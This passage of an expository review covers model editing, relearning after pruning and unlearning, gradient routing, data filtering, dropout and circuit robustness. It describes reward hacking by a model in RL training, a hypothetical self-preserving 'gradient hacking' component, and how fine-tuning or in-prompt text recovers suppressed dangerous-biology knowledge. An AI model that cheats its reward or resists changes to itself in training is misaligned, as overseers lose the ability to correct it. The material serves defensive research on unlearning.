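Correcting a model over time would require hundreds or thousands of edits, and each one changes the weights that later edits start from. Gupta and colleagues applied up to 1,000 ROME edits in sequence to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with each edit about a different subject. New edits almost always succeeded until some point between 100 and 1,000 edits, depending on which facts the researchers chose.

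The damage began well before that point. The models gradually lost earlier edits, gave more wrong answers about subjects similar to the edited ones, and did worse on standard language tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. The leakage formula points to a possible cause: each edit slightly changes the values of other keys, including those set by earlier edits. If each later edit moves an earlier value by 1% of its size, in a direction unrelated to the others, the movements partly cancel, and 400 edits move the value by about √400 × 1%, or 20%.

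After this gradual forgetting, a single edit caused the model to lose nearly all the facts added by earlier edits and fail the language tasks. Further edits could no longer add new facts. Gupta and colleagues call this sudden collapse catastrophic forgetting and the edit that triggers it a disabling edit.

They attribute both phases to the edited layer drifting away from its original weights until the rest of the model can no longer use its output. But their own results suggest a different cause for the sudden collapse under ROME. A disabling edit ruined the model even when they made it first, before any drift could accumulate. These edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones.

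A flaw in ROME's original code, which computed the key k\* inconsistently, probably contributed. The denominator in the formula for Λ is always positive when both copies of k\* are the same, but it can come close to zero when they differ. In the two-neuron example, the denominator was 1.25. If a mismatch reduced it to 0.05, the change to the weights would be 25 times as large.

Drift better explains the collapse under MEMIT. GPT-J withstood about 1,400 successive MEMIT edits before it collapsed, and the edit that triggered the collapse was harmless when the researchers applied it first, to the unedited model. Editing with MEMIT also undid only about a third as many earlier edits as editing with ROME.

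### Constrained edits

Another response to the damage is to forbid changes that would affect facts the editor wants to keep. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) treats many methods in this family as versions of one optimisation problem, which balances the new fact against protection for everything else. In ROME, the matrix C provides this protection, but only on average. *AlphaEdit* (2024) uses a null-space constraint, which requires the change to W to have no effect on the protected keys. If the change is Δ and k is a protected key, then

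Δk = 0, so (W + Δ)k = Wk

Suppose we want to protect the subject with the key (1, 0) in the two-neuron example. ROME changed the weights by (1, 4), which raised that subject's value from 1 to 2. A constrained edit cannot change the first weight, so it changes the weights by (0, 5). The Space Needle's value still rises to 5, and the protected subject's value stays at 1. But the value of the unprotected subject with the key (0, 1) now rises by 5 instead of 4.

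A null-space constraint protects only the subjects represented among the chosen keys, and it may shift more of the damage to other subjects. It also requires directions that the protected keys do not use. The keys in a real layer probably use nearly every direction at least slightly, so the constraint can only be approximate. Protecting other facts in the edited layer also does not remove the old fact from other layers.

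### Editing under realistic conditions

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual tests make editing look much more successful than it is. They tried six methods on questions that Llama-2-7B-chat had answered wrongly, making each edit separately on the original model. Accuracy averaged about 96% in the usual tests but 38.5% when the edited model had to answer as it would in normal use, where ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

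The usual tests use teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct earlier tokens of the answer while it predicts the next one. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model gets the first name wrong, it still receives "Wilhelm" before it predicts "Conrad". The tests also cut the output at the length of the correct answer and give credit for partial matches. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of each choice on 3,000 questions in Llama-3-8B. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a fine-tuning method.

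| Test conditions | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) | FT-M (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Instructions added to the prompt | 93.0 | 90.7 | 93.7 |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 85.1 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 78.3 | 70.4 | 75.1 |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6 | 52.9 | 52.8 |

The largest drop came from letting the model decide when to stop. Edited models often gave the new answer and then repeated it, went off topic or contradicted it. One wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" when the target answer was "April 1st". In such cases the edit did change the stored answer, so the final row overstates how often the fact itself failed to change. That row is still more relevant to anyone who wants to use the edited model.

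Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits in succession, with the key error in ROME corrected. Under realistic conditions, each of three models gave the new answer to only 0.1% of the edited questions after editing with ROME, and to at most 0.2% after editing with MEMIT. Correcting that error evidently does not prevent collapse over many edits. FT-M did best, averaging 40.5%, but the models edited with it answered at most about 20% of unrelated questions as they had before. GRACE, which stores edits in a separate module, left unrelated answers intact, but its edits yielded the new answer at most 2.2% of the time. MEMIT worked better when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, although none of the methods they tested with batches reached 30% in Llama-3-8B.

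*ALOE* (September 2026) compared editing methods and found that their results depended heavily on the model. Over sequences of up to 1,301 edits, ROME, MEMIT and MEND lost almost all their effectiveness on Counterfact in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They still worked in Qwen3-8B, but ROME preserved at most 20% of unrelated answers there. MEMIT and AlphaEdit also lost unrelated knowledge in exchange for handling paraphrases, though less than ROME did. The paper's own method made at least 95.5% of the requested changes and preserved at least 98.1% of unrelated answers in every combination of model and dataset. These figures are self-reported and do not show whether facts implied by an edit also changed.

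## Abilities that return when training resumes

Backup heads in GPT-2 Small respond to ablation within a single forward pass, with the weights fixed. Further training changes the weights and can restore even an ability that a damaged network has lost completely, which researchers call relearning. The training either rebuilt the ability or uncovered one that was still present, and telling these apart takes further experiments.

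### Pruned neurons for place names

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned three small language models (DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2) to find the names in a text and label them as people, places, organisations or something else. They ranked each model's neurons by how much their average activation on place names differed from their average on other words. They then set the weights of the top half to zero and trained the damaged model on the same task again.

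The table gives F1 scores for all types of name. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the names it finds. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Model | Neurons pruned | Intact | Pruned | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Top half for place names | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2 | Top half for place names | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
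| DistilGPT2 | Random half | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of the ability and regained most of it within two epochs of retraining. The DistilGPT2 results are harder to interpret, because pruning random neurons did far more damage than pruning the ones that responded to place names. Ranking neurons by their response to place names evidently did not identify the ones most important for the task in DistilGPT2.

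In DistilBERT, the concept reappeared in earlier layers. The last layer's share of the neurons most responsive to place names fell from 22.1% before pruning to 9.0% after retraining, while layer 4's share rose from 13.5% to 20.1%. In GPT-2, these neurons ended up spread fairly evenly over the layers. Lo and colleagues also report a shift to earlier layers in DistilGPT2, but they give conflicting figures for the last layer's share in the intact model, 25.8% and 7.0%, so even the direction of the shift is uncertain. These shares come from ranking neurons by how they respond, and a high rank does not show that the retrained model relies on a neuron.

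Lo and colleagues suggest that some neurons were "primed" to take over because they already responded to related words. One DistilBERT neuron originally responded most to a mix of words including "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs, its top words included "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". After eight, they included "Bronze" again, alongside "Maltese" and "Malaysian", so the neuron had combined its old role with a new one. In DistilBERT, neurons that took up place names tended to have responded to similar words before. In DistilGPT2, most neurons kept similar top words whether or not they took up place names, so this similarity was not specific to neurons that took them up. The researchers warn against drawing a definite link between a neuron's earlier responses and its new role.

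The pruned DistilBERT came close to its old score in two epochs, which is less surprising given that the pretrained model had learned the whole task in only three. A useful comparison would be to prune half the neurons of a pretrained DistilBERT that had never been trained to label names, then measure its score after two epochs of training.

### Silenced face units in VGG16

Miao and Dobs (2025), in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, tested whether a damaged network returns to using the same units. They used VGG16, an image network, trained to recognise 1,714 people's faces and 423 kinds of object. They defined face units as the 20% of units in the last convolutional layer whose removal most harmed face recognition, and defined object units the same way. Silencing the face units lowered face accuracy from 92.5% to 30.5%. Silencing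 the object units lowered object accuracy from 52.3% to 21.2%.

The researchers silenced units either only at the start of retraining, so that the units could recover, or throughout it. Face accuracy returned to its original level or higher in both conditions, even when they kept the face units and the object units silent together. Accuracy fell only on tasks left out of retraining. For example, object recognition got worse when they retrained the network on faces alone.

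The face units were therefore necessary for the trained network's performance, but the network could learn to do without them. Ablating the units without retraining the network can establish only that they were necessary.

Miao and Dobs silenced the original units again after retraining to test whether they had returned to their old roles. When the units had been free to recover, silencing the object units did about as much harm as it had in the original network, so the network had gone back to using them. This was true whether it was retrained on objects alone or on both tasks. The network went back to using the face units more fully after retraining on both tasks than on faces alone.

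The researchers attribute this difference to competition between the tasks, which they think forces the network to rely more on its specialised units. But the two-task networks had also lost both sets of units at the start, whereas the single-task networks had lost only one, so the extra damage could explain the difference.

Units may also return to their old roles because the weights around them survive. If silencing a unit leaves its connections to the next layer intact, those connections still suit its old output, so restoring that output may be the quickest way to reduce the error. The paper does not test this.

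When the face units stayed silenced throughout retraining, the object units remained about as important for objects as before. Miao and Dobs infer that face recognition did not take over the object units, but this does not quite follow, because a unit could keep its old function and gain a second one, as the DistilBERT neuron did. They also did not identify which units recognised faces after retraining, so the ability may depend on a new specialised group or be spread over many units.

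### Three reasons for fast relearning

Suppose an unlearning method, which is meant to remove an ability from a trained model, makes a model fail questions about viruses. Fifty steps of training on virology texts then bring the right answers back. The method may have left the answers in the model and only blocked them from reaching the output. It may instead have removed the answers but left related features, such as those for proteins and infections, that let the model relearn the answers quickly. Or the texts may have taught the answers from scratch, as they would have taught any model of similar quality.

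These explanations predict different results in three tests:

| Explanation | Does it relearn faster than a network that never had the ability? | Does the ability return after training on unrelated text? | Do facts missing from the retraining text return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The knowledge was only hidden | Yes | Often | Often |
| Surviving parts speed up rebuilding | Yes | No | Mostly not |
| The data teach it afresh | No | No | No |

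The essential control is a network that never had the ability but matches the damaged network in size, design and all other training. If the control also learns the virology answers in 50 steps, the damaged network's fast relearning is no evidence that anything specific survived. If the control takes 350 steps, something did survive in the damaged network, but it could be either the answers themselves or parts that helped to rebuild them. Retraining on unrelated text or on other missing facts helps to distinguish these possibilities, because neither can teach the answers directly. In practice, there is no sharp line between a hidden ability and one that needs a little rebuilding.

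Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) built this control in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a 100-million-parameter language model on English and Korean, and another of the same design on the English half alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both English and Korean text, until their outputs were almost identical. For comparison, they also trained a randomly initialized network to copy the same outputs.

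All three networks now behaved like a model that had never seen Korean. The researchers then trained each on Korean for up to 500 steps, at several learning rates. The formerly bilingual network learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at nearly the same speed. The result was the same for multiplication and division. Since the outputs and the retraining data were the same, the difference must have come from what remained in the weights, which no test of the outputs alone could have revealed.

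The experiment does not show whether the Korean ability was hidden or only partly removed. Training on unrelated text gives better evidence. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Some of the models had gone through circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activations on dangerous text, and these models quickly regained their knowledge of dangerous biology. Wikipedia contains some biology, but models that had never learned the dangerous material did not improve when trained on the same articles. The articles therefore had not taught the answers, so circuit breaking must have left much of the knowledge in place.

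Relearning speed measures how easily training can move a network from its present weights to weights that perform the task. It can detect things that ablation misses, but it does not reliably show where an ability was, because a network can relearn quickly in new components, as VGG16 did while its face units stayed silent. Slow relearning is weaker evidence than fast relearning, because a different learning rate or better data might have worked sooner. Lee and colleagues therefore judged each model by the learning rate that recovered the most, though even that gives only a lower limit on what someone could recover.

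### Copying the outputs into a fresh network

If an ability returns because the old weights still encode it, one solution is to train a new network by distillation. The new network, called the student, learns to reproduce the output probabilities of the existing one, called the teacher. Lee and colleagues first suppressed an ability in the teacher with a standard unlearning method, then distilled the teacher into a student with random starting weights. Because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs on the training text, it does not acquire knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but no longer affects those outputs.

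The students relearned Korean or multiplication much more slowly than their teachers did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the removed material. The results depended on how well the teacher had suppressed the ability. In the arithmetic test, the least successful student came from a teacher that still answered 6.8% of multiplication and division problems correctly and only 62% of addition and subtraction problems. A better teacher scored 1.3% and 80%, respectively.

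Training a fresh network is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the old one only partly. They call this method UNDO. It shrinks every weight of the suppressed model and adds random noise:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × noise

For example, if a weight is 0.8, the noise is 0.5, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the new weight is 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.35. With α = 0, the weights don't change, while α = 1 and β = 1 give a completely random network. The damaged network then learns to copy the suppressed model's outputs, which restores the abilities the researchers want to keep.

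Larger values of α slowed relearning but increased the computation needed for the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. β mattered much less, so the benefit seems to come mainly from weakening all the old weights.

UNDO worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, a pretrained 2-billion-parameter model. The researchers tried to remove knowledge measured by WMDP, a set of questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. UNDO slowed relearning, but scores on the general MMLU exam fell by about 5% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general performance. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, since it used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original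 training data.

### Confining an ability to chosen weights

Pruning after training requires finding the weights that hold an ability, and the place-name experiment shows how uncertain that can be. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) instead decide before training where in the network the ability will go. During training, the gradient determines how each weight should change to reduce the error on an example. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the example. A mask value of 1 lets the update through, and 0 blocks it.

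Suppose neuron A is an ordinary neuron and neuron B is set aside for an unwanted subject. Training on a text about that subject would normally change the weights of both. With a mask of 0 for A and 1 for B, only B's weights change, although both neurons still process the text. After training, the researchers delete B.

Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, 20% of which mentioned forests or trees. They added extra neurons, directed learning from the forest stories towards those neurons, then deleted the neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair side effects. They then retrained it on 64 forest stories. When they had labelled only some of the forest stories during the original training, gradient routing resisted this retraining better than leaving out the labelled stories did, though it made the model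 worse at other stories. Leaving out the forest stories was the most resistant method when they had labelled all of them. In that case, gradient routing did no better than RMU, a conventional unlearning method, once the researchers corrected for its general damage to the model.

In a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters, the routed words were 20 terms related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the chosen neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text and by even more, 1.94, on ordinary text. After 32 steps of repair on ordinary text and retraining on two biology texts, the increases were 0.18 on biology text and 0.03 on ordinary text. About nine tenths of the initial effect on biology had disappeared.

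The advantage with incomplete labels comes from what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on the labelled examples builds useful features in the chosen neurons. Those features also respond to unlabelled examples of the same kind and reduce the error on them, so the rest of the network gets less training signal to learn the same thing.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured this effect with an improved version of the method. This version blocks updates to the ordinary weights directly, and it switches off the chosen weights on some of the acceptable text so the model learns to work without them. They trained a model on English and Spanish stories and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the chosen weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as one trained normally on fewer than 1 million Spanish tokens.

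The researchers also trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, routing the biology articles to chosen weights, and then deleted those weights. The table shows how much biology text each model then had to be trained on to predict biology text as well as a model trained normally on everything.

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million |
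| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Gradient routing and deletion | 92 million |

The filtered models serve as controls. RMU's model regained biology with about a seventh of the text the filtered models needed, so it must have kept much of its biology knowledge. The model with deleted weights needed at least as much text as the filtered models. It may have resisted relearning partly because it was weaker overall, since routing slowed the learning of other subjects by about 6%. When the researchers compared it with filtered models stopped early to match its general performance, its relearning was much like that of a model trained without the biology articles.

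In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied gradient routing to reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by cheating. They added extra neurons to Qwen3-8B and confined updates from detected cheating to some of them. Before they deleted those neurons, the model used the detectable cheat on up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards it almost never cheated, even in ways the detector could not recognise. Cloud and Shilov's relearning tests used much smaller models, so it is less clear how well deletions last in a model this large.

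### Filtering the pretraining data

The most direct way to make an ability hard to recover is to never teach it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology, or 8.4% of the main training documents. A looser version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier that could approve them. Filtering did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities.

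The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of related scientific text over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood this far better than models protected by circuit breaking. Earlier methods applied after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

A model trained on filtered data never had the ability, so its slow learning shows how much training is needed when the model has no specific remnant of the ability to build on. It does not show that an ability can be removed as thoroughly once a model has it. Filtering also depends on recognising the relevant documents, and it requires a new training run for any subject that developers overlook.

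A model can also use knowledge it lacks when the prompt supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a scientific abstract containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about dangerous biology well. Circuit breaking made this harder, and combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. But no model withstood fine-tuning on the subject followed by questions with the answer in the prompt.

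## How gradient descent and mutation treat dependent components

Components that depend on each other are hard to change one at a time. If an attention head changes the form of a signal that a later head reads, the later head stops working, even if the new form would be better once both heads had adjusted. The same is true of genes whose proteins must fit together.

Mutation usually alters one gene at a time, and natural selection then keeps or removes the result. Genetic algorithms imitate this on a computer by making random changes and keeping the versions that score best. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, calculates a slope for every weight, which is how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. It then adjusts all the weights in the same step, each in the direction that lowers the loss. A simple thought experiment shows that gradient descent is not just a faster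 genetic algorithm.

### Two modules that must agree

Suppose a network contains two identical modules and a step that combines their outputs. This step passes the value on if the outputs match; otherwise it produces zero or noise, and the network fails. Ablating either module therefore does as much damage as ablating both, as in the earlier arrangement where both components are needed.

The modules protect each other from random mutation. A mutation in only one module makes their outputs differ, so selection removes it, even if the same change in both would have been an improvement. If a particular change appears in a given module once in a million offspring, it appears in both modules of the same offspring only once in a trillion.

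Gradient descent avoids the obstacle that mutation faces, even though it calculates each slope as if every other weight stayed the same. A slope describes only an arbitrarily small change from the current weights, where the two modules' outputs still match, so it doesn't reflect the failure that a larger mismatch would cause. Because the modules are identical, they receive the same update and continue to match.

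A short proof makes this more general. Let f₁ and f₂ be the outputs of the two modules, each a single number, and let C be the combining function, so the result is y = C(f₁, f₂). If C fully protects both modules from gradient descent, neither receives any training signal while they agree:

∂y/∂f₁ = ∂y/∂f₂ = 0 wherever f₁ = f₂

Now let g(x) = C(x, x), which is the result when both modules output x. Its slope is the sum of the two slopes above:

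dg/dx = ∂y/∂f₁ + ∂y/∂f₂ = 0

A continuous function whose slope is always zero is constant, so the combining function gives the same result whatever the modules compute, as long as they agree. It can therefore keep training from changing the modules only if they have no influence on the network.

The proof assumes that C is continuous and has a slope everywhere except at a countable set of points. A staircase function breaks this assumption because its value changes only in jumps. But its slope is zero between jumps, so it would block the training signal even to a single module, and a second copy would add nothing. A sharp crease, such as a penalty proportional to |f₁ − f₂|, also breaks the assumption, since it has no slope anywhere along the line where the outputs match. It would not protect the modules, because training software usually treats the slope at such a crease as zero, so the rest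 of the gradient can still move both modules together.

Critics have objected that dependence in a real network may arise from the computation as a whole, without a dedicated combining step like the one in the proof.

### A worked example

The following example is constructed for illustration. Each module has a single weight, and the loss is

L = ((w₁ + w₂)/2 − 1)² + 100(w₁ − w₂)²

The first term is smallest when the weights average 1, and the second penalises any difference between them. Both weights start at 0, where the loss is 1. The loss is lowest when both equal 1.

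| Change | w₁ | w₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mutation of w₁ to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.9025 |
| Best possible mutation of w₁ | 0.005 | 0 | 0.9975 |
| One gradient step of size 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.992 |
| The same mutation in both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.81 |

Mutating w₁ alone to 0.1 improves the average but adds a penalty of 1, so the loss nearly doubles. A single mutation of size m changes the loss by −m + 100.25m², so only mutations smaller than about 0.01 lower it. If we count added loss as a negative effect, the interaction score for moving both weights to 0.1 is 0.19 − (−0.9025 − 0.9025) = 1.995. The positive score again indicates that the weights depend on each other.

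The gradient at the starting point is (−1, −1). A gradient step of size 0.004 moves both weights to 0.004 and lowers the loss to 0.992. The penalty stays zero because the weights are still equal.

The coupling still makes training slower. Each step of size η multiplies any difference between the weights by 1 − 400η. If η is above 0.005, this factor is below −1, so the difference changes sign and grows with each step. At η = 0.01 the factor is −3, and a rounding error of one billionth exceeds 1 after 19 steps. With the penalty and a step size of 0.004, the weights need about 1,150 steps to come within 1% of the best solution, which a single step of size 1 would reach without the penalty.

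Very small mutations could also succeed here if they alternate between the two weights. For example, w₁ could move to 0.005, then w₂ to 0.01, and so on. The smooth penalty prevents large changes to one weight but allows a long series of tiny alternating ones, so it is milder than the penalty in the original thought experiment, where any mismatch is fatal.

### Recombination and dropout

In sexual reproduction, an offspring receives half its genes from each parent, and recombination mixes the alleles, or versions of genes, that a parent passes on. An allele is therefore combined with different alleles in each generation. Suppose ten alleles on separate chromosomes are useful only together, and one parent carries a single copy of each. An offspring has a 1 in 1,024 chance of inheriting all ten from that parent. Selection favours alleles that work in many different combinations.

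Some groups of genes escape this mixing. The t haplotype in mice is a set of genes on an inverted stretch of chromosome that rarely recombines with the normal version. The set disables sperm that lack it and spares those that carry it, like a poison combined with an antidote. This works only if the genes for both functions are inherited together.

Gradient descent has no direct equivalent of recombination. Each weight trains alongside the same other weights throughout, so nothing in the basic procedure discourages a component from depending on another specific component.

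The closest common technique is dropout, which randomly switches units off during training. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, say that one motivation for it came from a theory of why sexual reproduction evolved. In that theory, sex favours genes that work well with a random set of other genes, even though it breaks up combinations that already work well.

For each training example, dropout keeps each unit with probability p, often 0.5 for units in hidden layers. A network with n units can produce 2ⁿ smaller networks, all sharing the same weights. After training, every unit stays on, and each unit's outgoing weights are multiplied by p to keep its average contribution the same. With p = 0.5, a unit with activation 3 and outgoing weight 2 contributes either 6 or 0 during training, for an average of 3. After training, its weight is 1, so it always contributes 3.

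Dropout makes large groups of mutually dependent units nearly useless. If each unit is dropped with probability 0.5, a feature that needs 50 particular units is available in fewer than one in a quadrillion training examples. If ten separate groups of five units can each compute the feature, at least one group is complete in about 27% of examples.

A network could also protect a feature by making several copies of the same unit. Srivastava and colleagues consider this a poor solution because it is inefficient, like repeating a message sent over a noisy line. Four copies use four units to represent one feature, and all four are still missing in one of every 16 examples. Units with different but overlapping functions would use the network's capacity better. If this reasoning is right, dropout should encourage degeneracy more than exact redundancy. Compensation can also arise without dropout,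 as it did in Chinchilla 7B.

Their experiments mainly measured accuracy on new data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the error rate fell from 1.60% for a standard network to 1.35% with dropout, and to 0.95% when dropout was combined with a different type of unit, a limit on weight size and a larger network. These results show that dropout reduces overfitting, but not that it does so by breaking up dependent groups.

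The comparison between dropout and sexual reproduction is also imperfect. Recombination gives a gene new partners from another individual, whereas dropout removes a unit's partners for one example and then restores them. A network trained with dropout should therefore tolerate missing units, but its training does not prepare it for unfamiliar ones. Dropout would still undermine the two-module arrangement, because switching off one module would make the outputs differ and raise the loss. Training would therefore favour a combining step that did not require the outputs to match.

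### Whether a component can resist training

*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, applies similar reasoning to a hypothetical part of a network that steers training to preserve itself. If such a part, H, causes another part, X, to give wrong answers, gradient descent changes H's weights, its incoming connections, the connections from H to X, and X itself in the same step. Each change reduces the error. To persist, H would have to block all of these updates.

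Making the network fail if training alters H would not protect H either, for the same reason that the two-module arrangement fails. A lower loss later also cannot make up for a higher loss that H causes now, because each slope depends only on the current data.

A genetic algorithm is more likely than gradient descent to keep harmful parts. It can accept any change that lowers the overall loss, so a part that does some harm can survive alongside an improvement elsewhere that outweighs it. Gradient descent follows the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which normally includes removing the harm.

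The essay acknowledges that actual training differs from this ideal:

- Engineers often cap the size of updates, so very large weights could take a long time to change.
- Training averages gradients over a batch of examples, and opposing gradients can cancel out.
- In regions where the loss is very flat or curves sharply, progress can be slow.
- Some network designs include steps that gradients cannot pass through.

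In the constructed example, the penalty's sharp curvature limits steps to less than 0.005 when a step of 1 would otherwise be best. A component behind such a penalty could survive for much of a training run without blocking the gradient. The argument also applies less well when a model's outputs influence its later training data, as in reinforcement learning. The argument's author tried to construct self-preserving parts by hand and failed, but concedes that he or she may not have been ingenious enough.

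The opposite view is that a component may persist simply because disturbing it raises the loss. This is true of any useful component in a fully trained network, and it is not a special form of resistance. The more interesting possibility is a component that persists even though the network would do better if several parts changed together. Another constructed loss shows how this could happen:

L = w₁² + w₂² − 3w₁w₂

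When both weights are 0, changing either one alone raises the loss, but raising both by the same amount lowers it. Both slopes are zero, so gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged. But if a slight disturbance moves them to (0.01, 0.01), both slopes become −0.01, and training keeps moving the weights away from zero. Ordinary training is noisy enough to cause such disturbances.

A component is protected for longer at a true local minimum, where no small change or combination of small changes helps, though a large change might. Gradient descent could leave it in place indefinitely, and small mutations would also be unlikely to remove it. Components can also persist because the training procedure shields them, as the masks in gradient routing are designed to do.

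### Memorisation and reliance on single units

Training also affects how much a network depends on each of its units. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) compared networks that had learned a general pattern with networks that had to memorise. They trained image networks on three datasets, sometimes after randomly shuffling some or all of the labels. A network can learn shuffled labels only by memorising them.

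The researchers then ablated units in random order, setting more and more of them to zero, and measured accuracy on the training images. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than those trained on true labels. Adding random noise to all the units gave similar results. They chose zero ablation because replacing a unit's output with its average did more damage in these networks.

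Memorising may require more of a network's capacity than learning a simple pattern does. If a network uses most of its units to store separate answers, removing a random unit is likely to destroy some of them. The removed unit is more likely to be one that contributes little if the network has learned a simple pattern.

This difference might have been specific to false labels, so Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with the correct labels. The networks differed in their starting weights, learning rates and the order of the training data. The five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Among another 192 networks with varied training settings, the rank correlation between resistance to ablation and accuracy on new images was 0.914. The settings may have affected both quantities,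 so the correlation does not show that relying less on single units causes a network to generalise better.

Dropout gave networks limited protection against losing units. Networks trained on MNIST with dropout rates of 10%, 20% or 30%, using either true or fully shuffled labels, all tolerated the loss of about as many units as dropout had removed during training. Beyond that, the networks that had memorised shuffled labels failed much faster than those trained on true labels. The true-label networks were about equally robust at all three dropout rates.

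Morcos and colleagues had predicted this result. A memorising network can withstand dropout by copying information to other units, but training rewards only enough copies to survive the dropout rate. Suppose the network stores two copies of each answer and needs only one. Removing 10% of units at random destroys both copies in about 1% of cases, while removing 60% destroys both in about 36%. The experiment did not test for copies directly, so this explanation is inferred from the shape of the curves.

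Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations using statistics from a batch of examples, had a broader effect. CIFAR-10 networks trained with it consistently withstood ablation better than those trained without it. Their units were also less selective. The researchers measured selectivity as

selectivity = (highest class average − average for other classes) / (highest class average + average for other classes)

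A unit with an average activation of 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. Selective units are easy to interpret but were not especially important. In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage. Lo and colleagues found a similar problem with the place-name neurons in DistilGPT2.

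### Concentrated and distributed circuits

Networks that memorise and networks that generalise perform different computations, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of spreading one computation over more units. In *Grokking can be steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks that performed the same computation with different numbers of neurons. The task was addition modulo 31, in which the answer starts again from 0 after 30, so 20 + 15 gives 4.

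The networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. They first memorised the training examples and only much later solved new ones, a delay known as grokking. By then, they represented each number as an angle at several frequencies and added the angles. Other researchers had already worked out this algorithm, so Sager and colleagues could check that it stayed the same while they changed the training.

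They measured the size of the circuit in the first hidden layer from each neuron's outgoing weights. If aⱼ is the length of neuron j's vector of outgoing weights and the layer has n neurons, then

participation = (sum of aⱼ)² / (n × sum of aⱼ²)

Multiplying participation by n gives the effective number of neurons. If four neurons have lengths 1, 1, 0 and 0, participation is 2² / (4 × 2) = 0.5, so the effective number is 2.

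Standard training with Adam, a method that adapts the size of each weight's updates, gave an effective number of about 154, and about 84 of the 256 neurons were nearly unused. The researchers then rescaled the gradient for each neuron's incoming weights to the same length, keeping its direction. This raised the effective number to about 254. The networks still used the angle-based algorithm, but their average accuracy on new sums fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

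Standard training concentrates the circuit because the gradient competes with weight decay, which slightly shrinks the weights at every step. A neuron with a weak gradient loses more to decay than it gains from the gradient, and eventually contributes almost nothing. In the standard networks, participation was 0.997 when they had just memorised the training set, but fell to between 0.59 and 0.67 by the time they could solve new sums. The task does not require a concentrated circuit. When the researchers switched a trained network to equal gradients, participation rose from 0.60 to above 0.95 within 300 passes through the training data, and accuracy on new sums stayed above 98%.

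To compare how well the circuits withstood damage, the researchers deleted neurons from the first hidden layer without retraining. They deleted neurons at random, in order of largest outgoing weights, or by choosing at each step the neuron whose removal would do the most damage. For the first two procedures, they scored tolerance as the average accuracy as they deleted up to 80% of the layer. For the third, they counted deletions until accuracy fell below 50%.

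| Test | Concentrated circuit | Distributed circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance to random deletion | 0.674 | 0.770 |
| Tolerance to deleting the largest first | 0.332 | 0.581 |
| Neurons deleted in the most damaging order | 23 | 61 |
| Share removable when deleting the smallest first | 62% | 20% |

The distributed circuit did better in all three damage tests. Its advantage was smaller under random deletion, which often removes nearly unused neurons from the concentrated circuit. The last row shows how far each network can shrink before accuracy falls to 90% when the deletion order is reversed. The concentrated circuit did much better here because many of its neurons were expendable.

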